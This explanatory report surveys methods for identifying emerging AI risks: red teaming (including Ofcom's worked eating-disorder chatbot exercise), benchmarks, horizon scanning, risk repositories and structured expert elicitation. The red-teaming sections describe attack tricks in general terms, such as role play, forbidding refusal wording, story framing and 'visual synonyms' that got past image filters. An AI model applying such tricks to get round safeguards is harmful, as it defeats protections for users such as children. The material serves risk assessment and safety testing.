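# Identifying emerging AI risks by horizon scanning, expert elicitation, scenario exercises and incident analysis

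## Risk identification and the limits of red teaming

Risk identification is the step in risk management where people find and describe what could cause harm, before estimating its likelihood or severity. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this routinely. It is harder for foundation models, which are AI models, such as the large language model GPT-4, that developers train on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. People may use the same model to tutor children, write software and summarise medical notes, so its developer cannot simply list the uses and check each one.

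Red teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to make the model fail, is the most familiar way to look for trouble in such a model. Analysts also scan published material for early signs of change, question experts under fixed rules, analyse a system's parts to see where it could go wrong, construct scenarios of possible futures, rehearse crises in tabletop exercises, and study incidents and everyday use. Red teaming is a good baseline for these methods because most large developers practise it and the other methods are worth using mainly where it falls short.

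### Terms and steps

Most of the vocabulary comes from standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines risk identification as the "process of finding, recognising and describing risks". A full description covers a risk's sources, the events it could lead to, and the causes and consequences of those events. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets out these definitions and reviews the unsolved problems at each stage of managing risks from the most capable models.

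A risk source is any element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. A hazard is one kind of risk source, a property or condition that can cause harm once something activates it, such as high voltage or a pathogen. Poor data and unclear authority to decide are also risk sources, though neither is harmful in itself. For example, if a speech model can imitate any voice it hears, that ability is the hazard. The event might be a phone call in which a fraudster uses the model to pose as a bank's customer, and the consequence would be an emptied account. A filter that blocks every voice except a few approved ones would be a control, ISO's term for a measure that maintains or modifies a risk.

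Risk management has five steps. An organisation first plans, setting the scope of the work and how much risk it will accept. It then identifies risks, analyses how likely and severe they are, evaluates them against the criteria set during planning, and mitigates those that are too large. If nobody identifies a risk, nobody will estimate its likelihood or design a safeguard against it, however careful the later work is. In practice the steps overlap, and people may return to identification when they learn something new from outside testers or from use after release.

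Organisations usually record the results in a risk register. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a good register also documents the scope and assumptions of the search, the methods used and the changes between versions. This gives later readers some chance of distinguishing a risk that someone considered and set aside from one that nobody looked for.

Risk identification for foundation models is still immature. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) treats the lack of a settled procedure as a gap, proposes four design requirements and a first design, and demonstrates that design on a small subset of risks. Ziosi and colleagues find that many developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do (such as help with biological weapons) and what it tends to do (such as undermine safeguards). The frameworks cover less systematically the tools and access that a deployed model has,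 and the setting in which people use it.

### A red-teaming exercise from start to finish

As early as the 1960s, the US military used the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour against a "blue team" representing the United States. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term from there into computer security. The Frontier Model Forum's *What is red teaming?* gives an industry definition of AI red teaming as a structured process of probing systems for harmful capabilities, outputs or threats to infrastructure. The term is used more loosely in practice. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that participants at a December 2024 workshop on AI testing generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and acknowledged that no best practices for it existed.

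The clearest worked case is a fictional one in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The operator of a large social media service, used mostly by children, wants to add a chatbot that can produce text and images, and worries about content that promotes eating disorders.

The team settles the scope first. An AI specialist and an outside expert on eating disorders agree on a definition of the harm, with examples of content that does and does not meet it. They read the research, look at what users have already encountered elsewhere on the service, and ask the original model developer about known weaknesses.

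The next step is the threat model, which describes who could cause or suffer the harm, and how. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, put it as a question: "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" The team in Ofcom's hypothetical example answers this with personas. One is a child who finds harmful material by accident while asking about food and exercise, and another is a child who already has an eating disorder and uses code words to search for such material.

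The organisers must also choose which version of the model to test, and Ahmad and colleagues describe a trade-off. Testing a model without safeguards shows the developer the underlying risk, but the results may be out of date as soon as the safeguards are added. If the organisers test the released product instead, they see exactly how it behaves for users, but users may discover a flaw before the testers do.

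Testers first write prompts by hand using known tricks, such as asking the model to play a character or forbidding it to use the words of a refusal. In Ofcom's case, a language model then produces variations until the team has 10,000 prompts, and the team enters them all into the chatbot.

What counts as a finding? With that many outputs, automated classifiers have to do the judging, and the team computes an attack success rate:

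attack success rate = prompts that produced the specified harm ÷ all prompts entered

The team calculates it for the whole set and again for each type of content and each trick. In the fictional case, the chatbot is weaker on images than on text, and weakest against role play. When people judge by hand, they record more detail about each finding. OpenAI's testers typically record the prompt, the output, the category, a severity rating and the reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then decide whether an existing policy covers the example. If none does, they must write one or change what they want the model to do, so a finding depends partly on a policy decision.

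Finally, the team reports its results. Ofcom's service documents them for its managers, shares them with the model developer and with groups that support people with eating disorders, adds filters, and does not release the chatbot until the filters work.

Ofcom estimates that a first exercise of this kind takes 143 person-days. Of these, 43 are spent before anyone enters a prompt into the chatbot, 55 on running the attacks, and 45 on analysis and the report. The red team mostly measured a risk that somebody else had already found. The service suspected eating-disorder content before the exercise started, and during the first 43 days it refined that suspicion with published research, past cases and an expert's advice. These steps are small-scale versions of other risk identification methods.

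Red-teaming exercises vary in who does the testing. Ofcom reports that OpenAI invited 50 domain experts to test GPT-4, each for 10 to 40 hours over six months, and that Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers, who produced nearly 40,000 attacks in eight months. Some developers also use language models to attack other language models.

### Benchmarks and open-ended red teaming

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that testers give every model in the same form. The industry group ML Commons released one in April 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm, and each model gets a score for each category. These scores can be compared across models, while red-team results generally can't, because each team invents its own attacks. But a red teamer who notices that prompts beginning "tell me a story about" tend to get through can spend the afternoon exploring that weakness, whereas a benchmark's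 prompts stay the same. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024), researchers developed most of the specific risk tests for foundation models for research purposes, and intended only a few of them to assess how a model behaves in the real world.

Benchmarks and targeted red teaming both require someone to name the harm in advance. In open-ended red teaming, the organisers instead give testers access and loose instructions, and ask them to report whatever seems wrong. Testers have made discoveries this way. Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that converses in speech, found that the model sometimes unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encrypt and decrypt text in variants of Base64, a common text encoding, and OpenAI built further evaluations around that ability.

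Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises on models up to 2023, including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and found that giving testers freedom did not reliably lead them to test a variety of harms. Crowdworkers had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit, so harder areas may have gone untested. Specific instructions prevent this repetition but steer testers towards risks the organisers already had in mind. A crowd with loose instructions and plenty of time might do better than one with specific instructions or little time, but none of the six exercises tried it.

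Published research focused even further on harms named in advance. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers on red teaming and related attacks by the kind of risk each studied. In 102, the researchers started from a recognisable type of risk, such as hate speech or leaked private data. Only two left the problem to be defined from scratch. The count covers only research published up to early 2024, so it may understate how much open-ended red teaming companies do in private.

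### The 2023 workshop on red teaming as risk identification

On 12 September 2023, the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, held a virtual workshop on whether red teaming can identify new risks from foundation models. They wanted to inform the UK government before its AI Safety Summit that November. Participants came from universities, public research bodies, charities and other non-governmental organisations, companies, the legal profession and government.

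*Exploring red teaming to identify new and emerging risks* (Hicks, Guest and colleagues, 2023) concludes that red teaming is useful for assessing known and medium-term risks. Its key limitations concern unknown risks and chronic risks, which are harms that build up slowly over many uses, none of which looks like a failure by itself. The participants saw red teaming as one method among others, which the published summary does not name. They also thought that any duties governments might impose on developers should centre on whole risk-management frameworks rather than on a single method.

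This is modest evidence, because the workshop collected opinions on one day in 2023 and nobody there compared what red teams had caught with what they had missed. The conclusion is more credible than that evidence alone would make it, because most of it follows from how a red-teaming exercise works.

### Why the limits follow from the design

A red team can start only when a model exists, by which time the developer has made most of the design decisions, and it can reveal little about models that nobody has built yet. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) makes a related criticism of practice to date, contrasting "system-centric testing of already built systems" with a process in which the public has a say in what counts as harm. Results also go out of date, and CSET calls them a snapshot because a change to the model, its safeguards or the make-up of the team can change the outcome.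 This hardly matters for a flaw peculiar to one product, since the developer can test again, but it matters much more for a risk that governments would need years to prepare for.

The most fundamental limit of red teaming is probably that testers need some idea of a harm before they can look for it. As CSET points out, companies that organise a red team are in effect predicting how their model will affect the world. Those predictions determine who joins the team and which scenarios they test, so harms the company did not foresee can go untested. Automating the tests does not remove this limit, because a classifier trained on existing examples of offensive text recognises the kinds of offence in those examples and may miss others.

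The GPT-4o case is a partial counterexample, because testers noticed the model speaking in their own voices without being told to listen for it. But that is strange on first hearing, and a tester needs no special knowledge to report it, whereas a subtly dangerous step in a laboratory protocol looks like ordinary text to anyone who is not a chemist. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge to judge outputs as models become more capable. It therefore seems right to call red teaming weak on unknown risks, but too strong to call it blind to them. Open-ended red teaming can find a harm that nobody listed, provided that one of the testers would recognise it.

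Red teaming has trouble detecting chronic risks because it examines individual prompts and outputs, or at most single conversations. Suppose a chatbot gives a student correct, polite answers to every homework question for a year, and the student learns less than she would have without it. The attack success rate is zero however many prompts testers try, because the harm is to the student's learning and doesn't appear in any transcript. Some diffuse harms are easier to detect. Testers can expose a bias in hiring advice by comparing many outputs for applicants who differ only in name, but they have to suspect the bias first and know which comparison to make.

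Red teaming does not fully reproduce the conditions in which people use AI models. Criminals may spend hours wearing down a model's safeguards in long conversations, and one expert told Ofcom that red teamers struggle to match this. Another said that testers often reach a saturation point after 20 hours of reviewing content. Tests of a model alone also leave out the setting in which it is used. CSET gives the example of a cyberattack, where a model's uplift, or how much it increases what the attacker can do, depends on the attacker's expertise, how they use the model and the network under attack. Testing the model by itself may help with the first two factors but reveals nothing about the network.

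These problems persisted after 2023. In February 2026, Ziosi and colleagues found that most assessments examined AI models in isolation, and that testers might give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users would have. They also cited studies suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs detect too few risks.

Even for the risks it is suited to finding, red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. If 10,000 prompts drawn at random from real use produced no harmful output, one could say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. A service that handles a million prompts a day could still produce nearly 300 harmful outputs daily. A clean red-team result does not support even that bound, because the prompts are deliberately hostile and aimed at chosen harms rather than drawn at random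 from real use.

### What red teaming does better

Feffer and colleagues are critical of red teaming (in their paper's subtitle, they raise the possibility that it is "security theater"), which makes their evidence in its favour more convincing. In all six exercises, red teamers exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. All the models had already gone through other evaluations.

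Red teaming also produces unusually good evidence, of a kind that workshops cannot. A developer can reasonably disagree with a workshop participant's opinion that a speech model might imitate its users, but a tester's recording of the model doing so shows that it can. Anyone with access to the same version of the model can enter the same prompt and see how often the behaviour recurs.

Red-teaming findings can also become tests that developers reuse after the exercise ends. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator, open-ended testing exposed gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more prompts like the testers' own, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote each request that broke the rules. OpenAI could repeat this test with little extra work. Earlier, testers of the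 DALL-E systems had found "visual synonyms" that got past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before deployment. These are a developer's accounts of its own successes, but they are specific and describe flaws that it fixed.

Good evidence of a risk does not guarantee that a developer will act on it. None of the six red-teaming exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied led a developer to withhold a model, although Ofcom mentions that OpenAI limited the release of Voice Engine, which generates synthetic speech, after small-scale tests. Outsiders also cannot always check the evidence. Developers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases, and a full dataset, of 38,961 attacks, in only one of those, so red teaming's advantage over a workshop is largest for people inside the company.

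### Four questions for any method

A method that reaches further than red teaming, towards future models or slow harms, usually gives up some of this checkability. Whether the exchange is worth it depends on the answers to four questions:

1. What goes in? A red team starts from a model and a suspicion. Other methods start from documents, experts' opinions, a diagram of a system or records of past harm, and a risk that has left no trace in the material is unlikely to come out at the end.
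2. What comes out? It could be a prompt with its output, a ranked list, a probability or a story about the year 2030, and these are not equally useful to someone who has to decide on a safeguard.
3. What kind of risk can it reveal? The method may reach only harms that someone already suspects, or only sudden ones, or only those that have happened at least once.
4. How could anyone tell that it was right? For a red-team finding, one runs the prompt again. For a forecast one has to wait, and for some scenarios it is not obvious that any observation would count against them.

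## Horizon scanning for early signs of new risks

Horizon scanning means searching systematically for early signs of developments that few people have noticed, then sorting and ranking the findings. Scanners read research papers, patents, news stories, funding announcements and trade newsletters, and they ask people in their field what has surprised them lately. A scan can begin years before there is a model for a red team to test. Much of the evidence on how well horizon scanning works comes from conservation, where a group led by the Cambridge zoologist William Sutherland has run a scan every year since 2009.

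Scanners look for weak signals, which are early, ambiguous evidence that something may be changing. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, explain that these are hard to handle because most data contain errors and random variation. One odd report therefore rarely justifies an alarm, and people doubt a very odd one. The scanner then looks for a second piece of evidence, which may be just as ambiguous.

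*Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice* (Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, 2024) distinguishes exploratory scanning, which searches for issues not yet on any list, from issue-centred scanning, which follows a listed issue and collects signals that confirm or undermine it. Exploratory scanning matters more for unknown risks, which red teaming is poor at finding.

### A scan from start to finish

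*A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* (Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues) describes its method in enough detail for others to copy it.

1. The organisers set the question and the time horizon. They wanted novel, little-known developments that could affect biodiversity in the next 5 to 10 years. It is easy to make the question too wide. Wintle and colleagues mention a US Forest Service project that began with "natural resources and the environment" and, after some trial scanning, narrowed this to forests.
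2. Participants search. The 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers drew on their own research and canvassed other people by email, on social media and in conversation. They estimate that they consulted about 700.
3. Each participant submits two to five candidate issues. The total was 96.
4. The organisers tidy the list. They ruled six issues about current shifts in funding out of scope and merged duplicates, which left 88.
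5. Everyone scores every issue alone and in confidence, from 1 to 1,000, for novelty and potential impact. Participants received the list in one of three orders, so that tired scorers would not always shortchange the same issues. The organisers converted the scores to ranks, so a generous scorer counted for no more than a strict one.
6. The organisers remove what is already well known. They considered an issue too familiar if more than 55 per cent of participants had heard of it, and three issues exceeded that limit. Participants could argue for keeping a familiar or low-ranked issue, and they saved one. After a few other substitutions, 35 issues went forward.
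7. Participants investigate and discuss. Before a workshop in September 2025, each of them examined four or five issues that somebody else had submitted. Wintle and colleagues note that organisers of such scans usually give an issue to people who are not experts in it, because they have fewer preconceptions and the experts will speak up anyway.
8. Everyone scores each issue again after its discussion. The 15 issues with the best median ranks made the published list.

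This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and revise their answers. Anonymity makes them less likely to defer to senior colleagues. Removing familiar issues is a step specific to scanning. Wintle and colleagues say from experience that it needs a firm chair, because participants drift towards issues that are important but well known.

The familiarity rule also keeps well-known risks off the short list, however large they are. Sutherland and colleagues describe record global cuts in funding for science and conservation, but none of their 15 issues covers the cuts, because they are already happening and are widely discussed in the field. An AI developer that used only a scan to decide what to worry about would overlook large risks that are already familiar.

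Researchers in Cambridge have also applied the procedure to bioengineering. Wintle and colleagues list that field, conservation and Antarctic science as examples of the same approach. Wintle led a 2017 bioengineering scan that identified 20 issues. In a 2020 follow-up, 38 participants identified another 20, including gene drives in agriculture and malicious uses of neurochemicals. In the Antarctic exercise, 75 participants reduced about 1,000 submitted research questions to 80.

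### Five invented signals

Suppose a small panel is scanning for AI risks that could matter by 2032. It has five candidates, all invented for this example. Panellists give each one up to 10 points for novelty, plausibility and impact, and the organisers add up the median scores. (The conservation scans ask for a single score, but separate ones make it easier to see what changes.)

| Signal | First scores (novelty + plausibility + impact) | Second scores |
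|---|---|---|
| A lift engineer's blog reports a wrong bolt setting in a repair manual that a language model had rewritten | 8 + 6 + 8 = 22 | 8 + 2 + 6 = 16 |
| A preprint describes purchasing agents from two companies drifting to the same high price in a simulation | 6 + 7 + 8 = 21 | 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 |
| A police force warns of phone scams that use cloned voices | 2 + 10 + 8 = 20 | removed |
| An insurer's new policy excludes losses caused by "autonomous software agents" | 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 | 7 + 8 + 8 = 23 |
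| A speech therapists' newsletter mentions children who pause oddly, as if waiting for a voice assistant | 9 + 4 + 3 = 16 | 9 + 5 + 4 = 18 |

The voice scams rank third in the first round even though nobody on the panel thinks they are new. Their high scores for plausibility and impact offset their low score for novelty, so a scan needs a separate rule for familiar issues. The organisers remove the scams from the list because everyone has heard of them.

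Before the workshop, the panellist assigned to the lift manual finds the printed original, which has the same wrong setting. The model copied an old mistake, so the signal loses most of its plausibility. Another panellist points out that economists were writing about price collusion between simpler programs years ago, so the signal about purchasing agents loses two points for novelty.

A panellist who once worked in insurance explains that other insurers often copy exclusions like the one in the insurance clause, which had looked like dull legal drafting. If they copied this one, small firms would be running AI agents without cover, and their customers might have nobody to claim from when something went wrong. The clause moves from fourth place to first. If the panel has room for two issues, it now publishes the insurance clause and the purchasing agents. Under the first scores, the lift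 manual would have been one of the two.

The signal about pausing children doesn't make the list, although it is the only candidate that looks like a chronic risk. A red team would have had no reason to look for it. A scan can pick up such a signal, but a panel may still score it low because each instance seems trivial.

### What scans have listed about AI

Scanning is now common in technology policy. *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), draws on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025, run by bodies ranging from government units to international initiatives. It identifies key technologies including advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering. It also reports that early signals are hard to interpret and calls for robust standards. *Scan of scans*, from the German research institute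 Fraunhofer ISI, contributed a synthesis of 64 openly available scans to the review.

Polchar's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks* sets out an OECD method for governments that want to look specifically for dangers. It starts with a scan that adds less conventional sources to the usual reading, including patents, crowd forecasts and generative AI. Analysts then use futures wheels and scenarios that the OECD calls "Risk-Worlds" to work out how the risks might develop and interact. The method concentrates on where a risk comes from and which vulnerabilities contribute to it. That suits foundation models, because a weakness in one widely used model could affect many services at once.

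*AI-enabled future crime*, published in 2020 by Caldwell and colleagues at University College London, is probably the best-known scan of AI harms. They collected possible crimes from research, news and fiction. At a two-day workshop, people from universities, the police, government, defence and business then rated about twenty of them by harm to victims, criminal profit, achievability and how hard they would be to defeat. The highest-rated group included impersonation with fake audio or video, driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news. Burglar robots ranked near the bottom. The study is better at ranking threats than at discovering them, since novelty was not one of the four criteria and phishing was already an old problem in 2020.

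AI also turns up in scans about other subjects. Three of the 15 conservation issues for 2026 are AI technologies, and Sutherland and colleagues attach risks to each:

- Tiny models can run on cheap sensors in remote places and recognise an animal or a poacher on the spot. The sensor may not have room to store the raw recordings, so nobody can check the model's conclusions later.
- Chips that compute with light may use less energy per calculation but still increase total environmental damage if they make AI more widespread.
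- Digital twins, which are computer simulations of real systems, may lead people to neglect field observations, and decisions may stall when the simulation malfunctions.

Testers who attacked these models would probably find none of this, because the sensor could identify every bird correctly and still leave scientists without the recordings they need to check its results. Ecologists noticed the problem because they know what happens to data after it is collected. This is a good reason to scan for AI risks in the fields that use AI as well as among AI researchers.

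### Compiling what others have already written

Many lists of AI risks already exist, so a reader might reasonably ask why anyone should scan for more. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected those lists in a database maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The database holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents, arranged in seven domains and 24 subdomains.

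The team searched for published frameworks that classify AI risks across sectors and found 17,288 records. It screened 7,945 of them by title and abstract, using software that put those most likely to be relevant first, and stopped when further screening seemed unlikely to find anything relevant. It then read 91 documents in full and kept 43. It added another 31 that experts recommended between May 2024 and December 2025. The team then extracted every category of risk from these documents and adapted an existing classification until it fitted them.

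The average framework covered only 8 of the 24 subdomains, and even the broadest covered 20. More than 75 per cent of the documents discussed failures and limitations of AI systems, but only 7 per cent covered risks from interactions between AI agents, and 3 per cent covered the welfare of AI systems. Anyone who relies on one framework will therefore miss many risks that others have already documented.

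But a risk can enter the repository only after someone has included it in a published framework. By then, a scanning panel might well reject it as too familiar. The team also excluded documents in languages other than English and documents about a single type of risk, where a new danger may well appear first. The database does not record how likely or severe any risk is, so its size is a poor measure of how much danger there is.

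The repository is most useful to a scan as a record of known risks. Organisers can compare each candidate risk with the 24 subdomains before asking the panel to score it. A candidate that matches a subdomain can still be included, because a subdomain such as fraud is broad enough to contain new risks, but the person who submitted it has to explain what is new.

### Ten years later

Few people have checked whether a scan was right. Sutherland's group checked its first scan, from 2009, and published the results in *Ten Years On*. According to Wintle and colleagues, the reviewers summarized what had happened to each of the 15 issues, counted mentions in scientific papers and news media before and after the scan, and scored the change in each issue's importance.

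Of the 15 issues, five had become prominent and had widespread effects, among them microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect, and three had not emerged.

The group's surveys of conservation organisations show that the successes were not obvious at the time. In 2010, 77 per cent of those asked had not heard of microplastics as an issue, and 54 per cent had not heard of synthetic meat.

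This is a good record, though people tend to overstate it. The Applied Ecologists Blog's *Conservation issues on the horizon* (2019) states that almost all the 2009 issues had since grown in importance, a generous description of five strong successes and six moderate ones. The scanners were also judging their own scan, and prominence in the news is only a rough guide to real effects.

A more serious gap is that the review covered only the issues that the panel chose. This makes it possible to calculate the scan's precision (the share of the issues it flagged that grew in importance) but not its recall (the share of all important developments that it caught). Wintle and colleagues say that researchers still need to study what the scans missed. The candidates that the panel rejected in 2009 would be a good place to start. If 11 out of 15 of those also grew in importance, the scoring and discussion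 did not help the panel choose better issues.

Health-technology scanning can be tested more strictly, because a new medicine either reaches the market or does not. In 2004, Simpson and colleagues used this fact to assess a health-technology early-warning system with the standard techniques for evaluating diagnostic tests, which count missed cases as well as false alarms.

At least one AI issue from a horizon scan has been reviewed in hindsight. The conservation scan for 2016 included artificial superintelligence, and ten years later Sutherland and colleagues reported that it had developed rapidly. Their evidence is that conservationists now use AI to identify species, process sound recordings and draw maps. Those changes are important, but none of them is superintelligence. The 2016 panel was right that AI would matter to conservation, but it described the issue so loosely that almost any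 progress in AI would have counted as a successful prediction.

It is not clear that anyone has checked an AI scan in this way. The 2020 crime study would be a fair candidate because police forces and banks keep records of fraud and blackmail. The threats its workshop rated low could also serve as the comparison that the conservation review lacked. People who run AI scans now could make later checks easier by writing down what they would expect to see in five years if an issue were real. For the invented insurance clause, they might write down how many large insurers they would expect to have a similar exclusion.

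### Using language models to search and filter

Much of the work in a scan is reading, so that is the obvious task to give to software. The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025) reports a survey, carried out with the OECD, of 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries. Two-thirds already used AI in their work, and 60 per cent of those users applied it to horizon scanning. Those who used it for simple research tasks estimated that it made them about 10 to 15 per cent faster. These self-reported figures do not measure whether the software missed anything.

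*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs, one for searching and one for filtering, built by researchers at a British centre that scans for new medicines and medical devices.

The search program sends a list of queries to Google News, collects up to 100 results for each and merges the duplicates. It ranks an article higher if Google placed it on an early page of results, and breaks ties by the number of queries that found it. This is a sensible way to find relevant news but may be a poor way to find weak signals, because an obscure story that matches only one query and appears on the ninth page will rank near the bottom.

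The filtering program starts with a few documents that an analyst has marked as relevant. A neural network converts every document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the program ranks the unread documents by their similarity to the marked ones. The analyst reads some of the top-ranked documents and marks the relevant ones, and the program ranks the rest again. In one version, a language model also checks each document against written criteria, and the program adds the yes-or-no result to the similarity score.

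Schmidt and colleagues tested the program on documents that analysts had already sorted by hand. Their main measure was how much reading an analyst would avoid by stopping once 95 per cent of the relevant documents had turned up:

work saved = share of documents still unread at 95 per cent recall − 5 per cent

If the program has found 95 per cent of the relevant documents when the analyst is halfway through the pile, 50 per cent of the pile is left unread. The work saved is counted as 45 per cent, because someone reading in random order would also have about 5 per cent left after finding the same share of the relevant documents.

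The reported saving is around 65 per cent. The basic version averaged 42 per cent over 16 collections of documents, but four of those were benchmark sets from academic reviews, on which it did especially well. It averaged about 30 per cent on the 12 collections from real horizon scans. Results also varied widely. The basic version saved 56 per cent on a register of clinical trials involving AI but 0.3 per cent on 1,262 news articles about quantum technologies, where the analyst would have had to read 99 per cent of the articles to find the last relevant one.

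Even these savings are theoretical, because an analyst doing a real scan does not know how many relevant documents are left. Schmidt and colleagues therefore added a statistical rule that estimates when it is safe to stop, which reduced the saving to about 20 per cent. That is useful for a team that reads thousands of documents a month, but analysts would still have to do most of the work.

A single analyst decided which documents were relevant, so the 95 per cent recall figure doesn't account for any relevant documents the analyst missed. A program that looks for texts similar to known examples is also better suited to finding later reports of a new risk than the first one. Wintle and colleagues make a related point about keyword searches, which, like red teaming, need some idea of what to look for.

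There is only anecdotal evidence on whether a language model could propose the issues itself. In April 2024, Miles and colleagues asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot about weak signals of disease outbreaks, and then about signals that a disease would spread beyond the first outbreak. It gave practically the same answer to both questions. This was one short test, and the chatbot is now well out of date.

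In the conservation scan for 2026, the organisers discovered that participants had used generative AI to prepare two of the 96 submissions. The panel examined these two more strictly than the others, and neither made the final list of 15. But any two submissions picked at random would both have missed the list about 71 per cent of the time.

### False alarms, blind spots and ignored warnings

Critics can fairly say that scans raise too many false alarms. By the most generous count, four of the 15 issues from 2009 led nowhere, even after a panel had filtered them. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) replies that scanning is meant to improve preparedness rather than accuracy. This is reasonable as long as following up a warning takes few resources. If a third of warnings turn out to be serious, following up each one is worthwhile whenever it uses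 less than a third of the resources an early start would save. A few days of an analyst's time would easily meet that condition, but a ban on a type of model might not.

Some apparent false alarms may be successes, because the warning helped to prevent the harm. The 2016 conservation scan warned of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean as the ice retreated. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents such fishing for at least 16 years, so the harm did not occur. Sutherland and colleagues do not claim credit, since nobody can tell whether the scan had any influence. The same doubt would arise over any AI risk that developers fixed in time. This doubt makes scans hard to check, but people could also use it to excuse every warning that came to nothing.

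Scanners' blind spots seem harder to deal with. A panel can submit only what its members and their contacts have come across. The 2026 conservation scan has 26 authors, 19 of whom give an address at an institution in Britain. The team consulted about 700 people to make up for this, and it helped, since five of the final 15 issues came from people outside the author list. But the figure the team reports implies only that at least a little over a tenth of those consulted came from outside the richer countries.

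Automated searches may avoid some of the biases of human searchers, as Wintle and colleagues hope, but practitioners quoted in the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025) point out that AI tools rely heavily on English-language and Western sources, which can hide weak signals from elsewhere. If a chatbot is giving dangerous medical advice in Hausa, the first sign may be a complaint on a local radio programme, which an English-speaking panel and a search of English-language news would both miss. Organisers would do better to recruit people who follow such sources than to buy more software.

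Scans also find signals that nobody acts on. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested how effectively scans inform policy. They think decision-makers may be more likely to neglect a scan that researchers run without being asked. Officials also prefer to act on solid evidence, which the issues a scan looks for do not yet have.

Scans sometimes change decisions. Australia's International Biosecurity Intelligence System collects news and other online material about animal and plant diseases, and registered users with relevant expertise promote the important items and discard the junk. It once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and the Australian government began to decontaminate all used aquaculture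 equipment on arrival.

That warning reached a government that already controlled what came through its ports and needed only one new rule. Organisers of AI scans often address their findings to policymakers in general, so each policymaker can easily assume that someone else will respond. Before collecting any signals, the organisers could get a particular regulator or a developer's safety team to agree to answer every item on the short list, even if only to say that it plans to do nothing.

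## How structured expert elicitation works and how accurate it is

Structured expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements under fixed rules meant to reduce known biases and make each expert state how uncertain they are. The conservation scans used a light form to choose among candidate issues. Stricter forms produce estimates of quantities that nobody can measure directly. For a 1990 risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years, as Lorenz and Fritz report in *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

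The best-known procedures are the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model. They differ mainly in whether the experts talk to one another and in how much each expert's answer counts.

### What goes wrong when people simply ask

Suppose a developer asks five specialists at a meeting whether criminals will use its new model in a serious cyberattack within a year. Two of them answer "likely" and think they agree, but one means about 55 per cent and the other means 90 per cent.

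Asking for numbers would reveal that disagreement, but people are not good at giving numbers either. They are often overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. If an expert is 90 per cent sure of each of ten ranges, about nine of them should contain the true value. This match between stated confidence and how often the statements prove true is called calibration. People also anchor, which means they stay too close to a number they have already seen, even an irrelevant one. If experts read in a briefing paper that AI played a part in 3 per cent of last year's attacks, their estimates will probably gather around 3 per cent.

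Meetings add their own problems. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) reviewed two decades of psychological research and reported that the person who talks most has a large influence on a group's opinion, although how much people talk has very little to do with their knowledge. Members also feel pressure to conform, and much of what they say serves their own interests or the group's rather than helping to answer the question.

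Deferring to the most senior person doesn't improve accuracy. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues cite evidence in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are very poor guides to who will judge well. The best guide is how someone did on closely related questions, but organisers rarely have that record when they choose a panel.

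### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and described an early experiment in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. The experts were four economists, a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and their final estimates from 167 to 360.

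The classic version uses four questionnaires, as Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) explains in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*. In practice it goes roughly like this:

1. Each expert answers the question alone.
2. The organisers send everyone the median answer and the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers. The experts answer again, and anyone still outside that range explains why.
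3. The organisers circulate the explanations without names. The experts may write counterarguments, and they revise their answers if they wish.
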